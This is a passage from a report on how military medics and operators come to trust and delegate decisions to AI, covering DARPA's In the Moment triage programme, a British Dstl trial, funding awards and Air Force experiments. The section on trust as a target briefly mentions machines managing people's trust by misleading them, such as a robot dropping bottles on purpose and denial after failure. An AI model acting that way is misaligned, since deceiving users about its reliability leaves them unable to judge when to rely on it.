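An update can also make a system more accurate on average but less accurate on important cases. Suppose a system ranks 85% of all cases correctly. After an update, it correctly ranks 95% of ordinary cases, which make up 80% of the total, but only 60% of head injuries, which make up the rest. Its overall accuracy has risen to 88%. A medic who ranks 75% of head injuries correctly should now go back to ranking them herself, but she can't tell this from the overall accuracy.

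Stale trust shows when people keep delegating a type of case at the same rate after the system's accuracy on it has changed. A unit can detect this only if it records the system's version and tests each new version on each type of case. It should also compare the trust model's errors before and after each update, since a sudden increase suggests that people have noticed a change that the model does not account for.

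People may notice a change but blame the wrong system. Parakh and Feigh had 26 people command aircraft in a naval battle game, with one AI advising on defence and another on attack. Scores depended mainly on the timing of defence, but after losing a game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attacks. The researchers inferred blame from these changes in play, so other explanations are possible. Still, if an update damaged one of a medic's two AI systems and the consequences appeared late, she might lose trust in the other.

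### Results from unlabelled deciders

DARPA (2022) described a test in which triage professionals would choose whom to delegate to without knowing whether a decision came from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm or a human. Dstl also hid the AI in the British trial, telling participants only afterwards that the "lead medic" they had judged was an AI. The trial took place at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at RAF Brize Norton, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*.

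Ratings collected this way do not show whether medics would delegate to a decider they knew was an AI, and it is hard to predict whether knowing this would make them more or less willing to delegate. In the donation experiments by Hüholt and Szech, more people delegated to an AI than to a human. But Fike and colleagues describe a study in which high risk lowered trust in AI advice relative to human advice.

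*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested alignment using 121 participants who knew they were dealing with AI. The participants first completed a questionnaire about their values, then saw three AI advisors respond to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. One advisor recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another gave the same recommendation for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite choice.

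When participants chose an advisor to consult, they picked the third advisor 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. When they imagined using the advisors for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the fully aligned advisor, but no advisor was a consistent favourite. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices when the AI would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them.

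The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so participants might sometimes have preferred the other. Even so, if 38% of medics refused both systems and 85% of the rest chose the aligned one, only 53% of all medics would delegate to it.

A direct test would be to show medics identical decisions and tell half of the medics, chosen at random, that an AI made them. If a model fitted to the medics who weren't told makes poor predictions for those who were, its results don't apply to a system that medics know is an AI.

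### An AI that repeats its user's bias

An AI matched to a medic can copy preferences that it should not, such as favouring her own unit. The technical appendix of *DecisionFlow* openly calls the settings for fairness, risk aversion and other attributes "target biases". Affiliation focus was also one of the attributes in the British trial. Parakh and Feigh cite research suggesting that systems fitted closely to their users can strengthen confirmation bias, because they keep presenting information that agrees with the user's existing beliefs.

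A user who shares a system's bias is unlikely to notice it. If a medic favours her own unit, a system that also favours it when ranking casualties will look right to her, and her trust will rise. Someone else has to test the system, for instance by swapping the units of two casualties and leaving their injuries unchanged. If the order of treatment changes, the system is using the unit to decide.

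The harm also grows with the number of copies. A biased medic affects the people she treats, but if a service set forty tablets to match a respected senior medic, her preference would affect every casualty those tablets ranked, and other medics' disagreements would no longer limit its effect.

### When trust becomes the target

Kitware describes trust as the central metric of In the Moment and says DARPA aims to raise the share of decisions people delegate to AI from 60% in the first phase to 85%. A team could reach that target by building a better system, but also by choosing a weak baseline for comparison, giving the system a warmer voice or hiding its failures. The earlier examples of a robot dropping bottles on purpose and of denial protecting trust after a failure show that machines can manage people's trust by misleading them.

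Accurate information and persuasion affect delegation differently. Suppose medics delegate 60% of cases, whether or not the system is good at them. If accurate information about the system raises the rate to 80% for cases it handles well and lowers it to 30% for cases it handles badly, the medics have learned to tell these cases apart better. A new design that raises both rates to 80% has only persuaded them to delegate more. This is another reason not to judge a design by its overall delegation rate.

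Experts surveyed in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) supported requiring autonomous teammates to watch for conditions in which they are likely to fail and to tell people not to rely on them then. The requirement received an average rating of 4.25. Such warnings would often lower trust, so a developer whose bonus depended on how much people delegated to the system would have a reason to leave them out.

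### Whether trust is the right thing to calibrate

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it does not suit. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and hurts her head. The advice is accurate and her trust in it is justified, but nobody has asked whether she needs the shortest path, or whether she should wait or turn back.

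Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible consequences, from large-world problems, in which even the goals may be unclear. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the AI's output with, and a fixed standard. In a large-world problem there may be no correct answer, and talking to the AI may change what the person wants. They would rather people and AI work out the goals, options and uncertainties together, with delegation as only one possible strategy.

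Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal definition of good reliance, based on decision theory, would not be enough on its own, because it assumes known values for every outcome, and settling those values is the hard part. They also admit that judging decisions by their process is difficult, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success.

Their argument is conceptual and not backed by an experiment, but it fits triage decisions on which experts disagree. The remedy they propose is harder to apply in triage, because a medic with twenty casualties has no time to negotiate goals with a machine. She and her unit would have to do that beforehand, in training.

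### Objections to off-the-loop triage

Some people reject off-the-loop triage however accurate the system is. One expert in the 2023 survey wrote that decisions that could lead to injury or death "need to always have a 'human' component". The respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents, but more experience would not necessarily change a moral objection.

Supporters can reply that people also die waiting for a human to decide. If a medic needs 30 seconds to review each of twenty casualties, the last one waits ten minutes for approval. This reply is convincing when no qualified person is free. It does not justify removing a medic who has time to decide, and critics may fear that an army with such a system would send fewer medics.

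A second objection concerns responsibility. A medic who never saw a decision can't explain it to a casualty's family, and distance from a decision may also make people behave worse. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an experiment, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, but only 12% to 16% asked for honesty when they delegated the reporting by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. Cheating for a few cents is very different from triage, but a commander who adjusts a priority setting could feel similarly distant from its effects.

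As supporters may point out, a written profile is easier to inspect than a medic's intuition, and logs record what the system did. But neither establishes who must answer for a death, so before anyone used the profile, the service would have to name the person who approved it.

The casualties also have an interest in whose priorities should decide, but nobody asked them. In advance care planning, policy requires a patient's representative to follow the patient's wishes, although *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* notes that human representatives often reinterpret or override them under stress. A human medic also imposes her own priorities, and an AI could apply a profile that the public or the service had agreed on. But that defence of using an AI weakens the case for matching it to each medic, because an agreed profile would differ from what many medics prefer.

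Critics can also object that a medic's willingness to delegate does not make delegation right. Turek (2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust, which is a stronger claim than saying medics will accept the system. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide* sets a similar standard, that people should be willing to trust AI "and not be foolish to do so". The programme also has advisers on ethics, law and society. The trials so far have measured whether resemblance increases trust and delegation. To meet DARPA's standard, researchers would also have to compare deaths, delays and unfair choices under off-the-loop triage with those under triage by a hurried medic, including cases in which the aligned system is wrong.

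## How government programmes fund and use this research

Comparing off-the-loop triage with triage by a hurried medic would take military participants, realistic simulators and years of funding. Defence agencies can supply all three, so their officials have a large say in what researchers can study about soldiers' trust. DARPA's In the Moment is the programme that deals most directly with delegation.

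### What In the Moment set out to do

The programme took its original method of evaluation from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends on a scan, so researchers ask several of them to draw the boundary and check over many trials whether an algorithm's boundary falls within the range of theirs. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek proposed evaluating decisions the same way, by giving trusted people and an algorithm the same difficult scenarios and seeing where the algorithm's decisions fall among the people's.

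Suppose experienced medics score between 0.1 and 0.6 on affiliation focus. An AI at 0.5 is within that range but is a poor match for a medic at 0.1, while an AI at 0.9 is outside the range even if it perfectly matches an unusual medic. A service could therefore use the range to limit how far an AI adapts to its user. The range would not reveal a bias that all the experienced medics share.

DARPA now lists four goals for the programme:

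1. Find a way to assess and describe how different people make high-stakes decisions.
2. Build virtual-reality tests that reproduce the pressures of those decisions.
3. Develop algorithms that researchers can align with a person or a group, and test whether people delegate to them.
4. Develop a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across domains.

DARPA now says it studies the alignment of "super intelligence (SI)" with individual people. Its earlier documents said "AI" or "algorithmic decision-makers". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the published trials used ordinary language models and a program that retrieves earlier triage decisions.

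### Teams and phases

DARPA chose the research teams in 2023 and divided the work into four parts (DARPA, *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*, 2023).

| Task | Teams |
|---|---|
| Identify and measure people's attributes | Raytheon BBN Technologies; Soar Technology |
| Build algorithms that match them | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
| Design and run the evaluation | CACI International |
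| Advise on ethics, law and policy, and reach outside experts | University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security; Institute for Defense Analyses |

Kitware and Parallax therefore do not evaluate their own work. This removes one conflict of interest, but all seven organisations depend on the same funder, and each is more likely to receive further funding if the results are successful.

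DARPA planned a 24-month first phase on triage for small military units and an 18-month second phase on mass-casualty events. A possible third phase would prepare the technology for an organisation that wants to use it. The plan has since changed. According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims for off-the-loop delegation. If this phase still lasts 18 months, it will end around October 2026.

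The technology also differs from what DARPA first expected. In 2023 Turek thought that difficult triage decisions would probably require methods that do not rely mainly on training data, because methods that do can be brittle. Kitware later used language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of data, although it gives them only a few worked examples of triage. It tested them on simulated patients with varying body types, vital signs and injuries.

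One task for the second phase is to match several attributes at once. Kitware's earlier method chooses the option whose ratings are closest to the user's profile, and an irrelevant attribute can distort that choice. Suppose a medic has targets of 0.2 for merit focus and 0.8 for affiliation focus, and both casualties are strangers to her. Affiliation should not matter, but the language model still rates it.

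| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance using both | Distance using merit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat casualty A first | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Treat casualty B first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The system picks B when it uses both attributes, because of an affiliation rating that is irrelevant to this case, and A when it uses merit alone. Kitware has therefore added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a case. A wrong prediction could also do harm, for instance if the system ignored affiliation when one casualty did belong to the medic's unit.

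Kitware also reports that the phase's main target is to increase, from 60% to 85%, how often people prefer delegating to an aligned system over a baseline. Someone with no preference would choose the aligned system 50% of the time. The trial with American military personnel reached 85%. If 64 people each made one choice, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9 points, so the true rate would clearly be above 60% but could be below 80%.

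Public budget summaries give little idea of how much this research costs. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a DARPA budget line for basic research, with $360.5 million requested for the 2026 fiscal year. The line covers "trusted algorithmic decision-making" along with quantum computing, microelectronics and medicine, and the summary gives no separate amount for research on trust.

### The 2025 small-business topic

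To align an AI with a medic, a team has to know which of her attributes affect her trust in it. DARPA has no standard set of these attributes, so in August 2025 it asked small businesses to look for ones that predict trust across domains. Applicants had seven weeks to respond.

US small-business research awards usually start with a feasibility study, called Phase I, before the company gets money to develop its idea in Phase II. (These phases are separate from those of In the Moment.) For this topic, DARPA accepted only proposals that went directly to Phase II, so applicants needed a method that their earlier research already supported. DARPA strongly preferred work from the previous five years on military decision-makers.

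Companies had to deliver an "architecture" that models a person's attributes and uses them to predict that person's choices. DARPA told applicants that the architecture need not be working software and that a key criterion was whether it predicts trust. It classed the topic as fundamental research, supplied no data and set no domain. It encouraged experiments with people and allowed companies to connect their work to In the Moment, but required neither.

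DARPA also wanted companies to study delegation to people as well as to algorithms. The comparison is useful because, if a cautious medic refuses to hand decisions to either colleagues or machines, her caution predicts how she delegates in general, and an AI that shares her priorities may not change her mind.

The open terms set no shared test, so DARPA would be unable to tell which architecture was better. When applicants asked about metrics, DARPA replied that the topic was "a competition of ideas". One company could then report a correlation of 0.4 between an attribute and trust among nurses, while another could report that its architecture predicted 70% of analysts' delegation choices. DARPA could solve this by testing every architecture on the same unseen scenarios and participants at the end.

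The topic led to at least one contract, which CoVar (2026), an AI company in Virginia, announced in April that it had won. CoVar will develop VectoredAI, which is meant to represent a person's attributes as probabilities and act as a plug-in that aligns other AI systems with that person. The company will draw on software it built for ASIMOV, another DARPA programme. That software lets users create dilemmas and test how people and algorithms resolve them.

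According to HigherGov's *HR0011269E131* (2026), the award is worth up to $1,799,874, of which DARPA had committed about $700,000 by March 2026. The work runs until March 2028 and could continue for another year. HigherGov lists it as a prototype agreement, although DARPA described the topic as fundamental research, so the award does not clearly separate studying trust from building a product.

There is probably a second award. Federal Compass' *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Awarded Contracts* lists $700,000 for Energy and Security Group in February 2026, for a project called "Assessing KDMAs for Trust in ADM Using Decision Modeling". DARPA uses "KDMA" for a decision-making attribute and "ADM" for an algorithmic decision-maker. The title and amount fit the topic, but Federal Compass does not link the award to it.

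### The British trial

Dstl brought In the Moment's equipment and methods to Britain in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants first made decisions in desktop scenarios, which gave researchers a baseline for each participant's attributes, and then in virtual reality. The scenarios involved mass casualties, which DARPA had originally planned as the subject of its second phase. Participants then reviewed the choices of a "lead medic", an AI set to be either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate.

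This question appears to let participants refuse, unlike a forced choice between two systems. The share who refused even the aligned medic would therefore be one of the trial's most valuable results.

Researchers could only partly compare Dstl's trial with the American one. Both covered merit and affiliation focus, but Dstl also studied how medics weigh the quality and length of a patient's remaining life, while the American researchers studied personal safety and the choice between searching and staying.

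Dstl planned to use the analysis in its own research on human-AI teams. Its account, published on 26 March 2026, gives neither the results nor the number of participants. That number matters because the American trial found only a weak correlation between alignment and trust, about .22. With one rating per person, a study needs about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. A smaller trial could still be informative if it showed each person both an aligned and a misaligned medic, because that design needs fewer people.

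Dstl suggests that more confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups faster, with decisions guided by the principles of an experienced medic. The trial matched the AI to each participant instead, so it did not test this arrangement, and a novice might trust an AI that copies her own priorities more than one that follows an expert's. To support the claim, Dstl would need to compare the two kinds of AI and measure both how willing people are to delegate and how many casualties get the right treatment.

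### Earlier and parallel programmes

DARPA had earlier sought to base trust on competence. In *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), it announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to develop systems that keep assessing their own performance and report it to their human partners. Its programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

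A simple calculation often settles the choice between a more accurate car and a more experienced one. Suppose each run gives one right or wrong identification. With 900 right out of 1,000, the first car's true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. With 99 right out of 100, the second car's is probably between 95% and almost 100%, so the rider should take the second. If the second car had instead got 20 right out of 20, its range would start at about 84% and the choice would be unclear. A competence-aware system therefore has to report how much evidence it has as well as its accuracy, and its users have to know how to combine the two.

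Such reports help people decide when to supervise the machine, but only in tasks that have a right answer.

Other DARPA programmes studied different influences on trust. The Explainable AI programme funded systems that give reasons for their outputs, and Air Combat Evolution used dogfights to study how far pilots trust an AI to fly. ASIST, which produced the Minecraft data, examined how AI agents could understand and advise teams.

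The Air Force has also paid for smaller studies of trust. In Innovare Advancement Center's *Trusted AI Challenge Series* (2021), the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners offered about $500,000 in total for one-year grants of $50,000 to $100,000. One topic was how human analysts and an AI could calibrate their trust while preparing reports together. The topic description used Mayer and colleagues' ability, integrity and benevolence as the main bases of trust, with the caveat that they generally apply when the partners intend to cooperate. Universities outside the US could apply. The grants were long enough for an experiment but too short to follow how trust changes over several system updates.

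The Pentagon has also looked for better measures. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported its open call for companies to develop and validate tests of users' trust in AI. The Pentagon wanted to know what dimensions trust has and how it relates to other concepts. Companies had 27 days to submit a two-page paper, and those that advanced would have to create a "Digital Proving Ground" to show whether their idea could work. The call asked for a "comprehensive" measure, which may be too much to expect of one instrument.

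More recent projects put more emphasis on speed and automation. Sweetspot (2026), a site that collects contract notices, describes a DARPA programme called DISCORD, one strand of which aims to improve human-AI collaboration and the speed of decisions. Aptima's *DARPA Contract Extension Fuels Development of Adaptive AI Agents* reports awards of $1.799 million for software agents that work with human teams, learn from them and help plan missions. Both projects depend on people being willing to use the resulting systems, but willingness to delegate is not their main subject.

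### What the Air Force measures

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third experiment, American, Canadian and British operators worked with AI tools from seven development teams to plan "courses of action", such as the route and supporting aircraft for a bomber. The US military's media service, DVIDS, published the initial results.

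| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best systems |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best AI systems against ordinary human performance. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said the AI was up to 90% faster, which would reduce 19 minutes to 1.9. A time below one minute would be at least 95% faster. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand.

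The account mentions trust only in participants' remarks. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said she had been sceptical, but that her trust increased because some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good foundation. She was describing adoption of the AI rather than delegation to it.

The published results do not show whether the operators noticed invalid plans. When a system is right 97% of the time, only about one plan in 33 is invalid, so an operator may stop looking for them. DASH could have measured this by recording which plans operators accepted and comparing those decisions with the experts' verdicts. The same record would have shown whether people were right to trust the tools more by the end.

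Speed can also take a person out of the loop without anyone deciding that it should. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* reports that in another DASH experiment, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check them all. In practice, she would have to let software choose the few she sees, so she would be delegating that decision even if she approved the final plan.

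In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force's Major General Luke Cropsey favours more cautious uses, limited to narrow tasks where operators still have a good idea of what the result should look like and can second-guess the system. This works as long as operators keep that intuition.

The Air Force and the Army are taking different approaches to AI in personnel decisions. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) quotes the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, as saying that the service is automating background work for promotion boards but "not letting AI pick". The Army announced that it would use AI to screen out uncompetitive candidates so that people have fewer decisions to make. If nobody reviews the rejected files, the Army has delegated those rejections to the AI.

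Trust was still a concern in September 2026. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that the Air Force's plans depend on it, and that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. At a conference that month, Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of counter-drone weapons seller Epirus, said he wants people in the loop of drone defence at first but eventually outside it, because they may have only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). The time pressure is real, but Epirus would benefit if the Air Force agreed with him.

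Training is a common proposal. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) covers a report by the research organisation RAND, which recommends certificates that airmen can accumulate to build their AI skills. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise argues that success will depend less on inventing technology than on spreading its use and keeping people who understand it. Such training would have to cover the systems' failures as well as their strengths to make trust more accurate.

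The Pentagon is also spending far more on AI-enabled equipment than on known awards for modelling trust. For the 2027 fiscal year it requested nearly $1 billion to buy aircraft that fly under AI control alongside crewed fighters, more than 500 times the most that CoVar can receive. Aircraft cost more than experiments, but the Air Force will need to know when pilots should let those aircraft fly without intervening, and a small fraction of the purchase price would pay for a large study.

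### How military sponsorship shapes the research

A sponsor's needs influence which questions researchers ask. The 2021 Air Force competition used relevance to the Pentagon's missions as a primary criterion for selecting projects. DARPA's small-business topic refers to expanding off-the-loop algorithms. CoVar's technology chief, Pete Torrione, presents lack of trust as a barrier to AI adoption, one that his system could lower. If researchers assume that too little trust is the problem, they may study how to increase delegation and neglect cases in which people should refuse to delegate.

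The programmes also include safeguards. Competency-Aware Machine Learning aimed to tell people when a machine needs supervision, and In the Moment pays for experts on law and ethics. Its researchers have also published disappointing results, including those from the early trial with 32 practitioners. A funder with no stake in whether medics delegate more would provide a more independent test. A health research agency, for example, would also ask patients whose priorities an AI should follow.

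DARPA's sponsorship helps with recruitment because the agency can work with military units, while a civilian laboratory would struggle to find dozens of combat medics. The agency is also interested in novices who face hard decisions because no expert is available, and who may need a triage system more than experienced medics do. But soldiers share training and rules that civilians do not. A preference for one's own unit, for example, may affect a medic's trust on a battlefield but not in a city ambulance service. Researchers would have to repeat the trials with paramedics before applying the results to them.

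How much projects publish varies widely. The Pentagon normally lets researchers publish unclassified fundamental research, and Kitware has released its In the Moment software as open source. Kitware counts 60 related publications with its university partners, including 14 at two leading AI conferences in 2025. Such conferences mainly publish work on algorithms, so the total is weak evidence of how often anyone tested people's trust. The public DASH results are a few headline figures in a news article. Outsiders cannot recalculate them without the number of plans, the judges' criteria and each system's score. The Air Force could publish those details for the unclassified parts of the experiments without revealing how it would fight.
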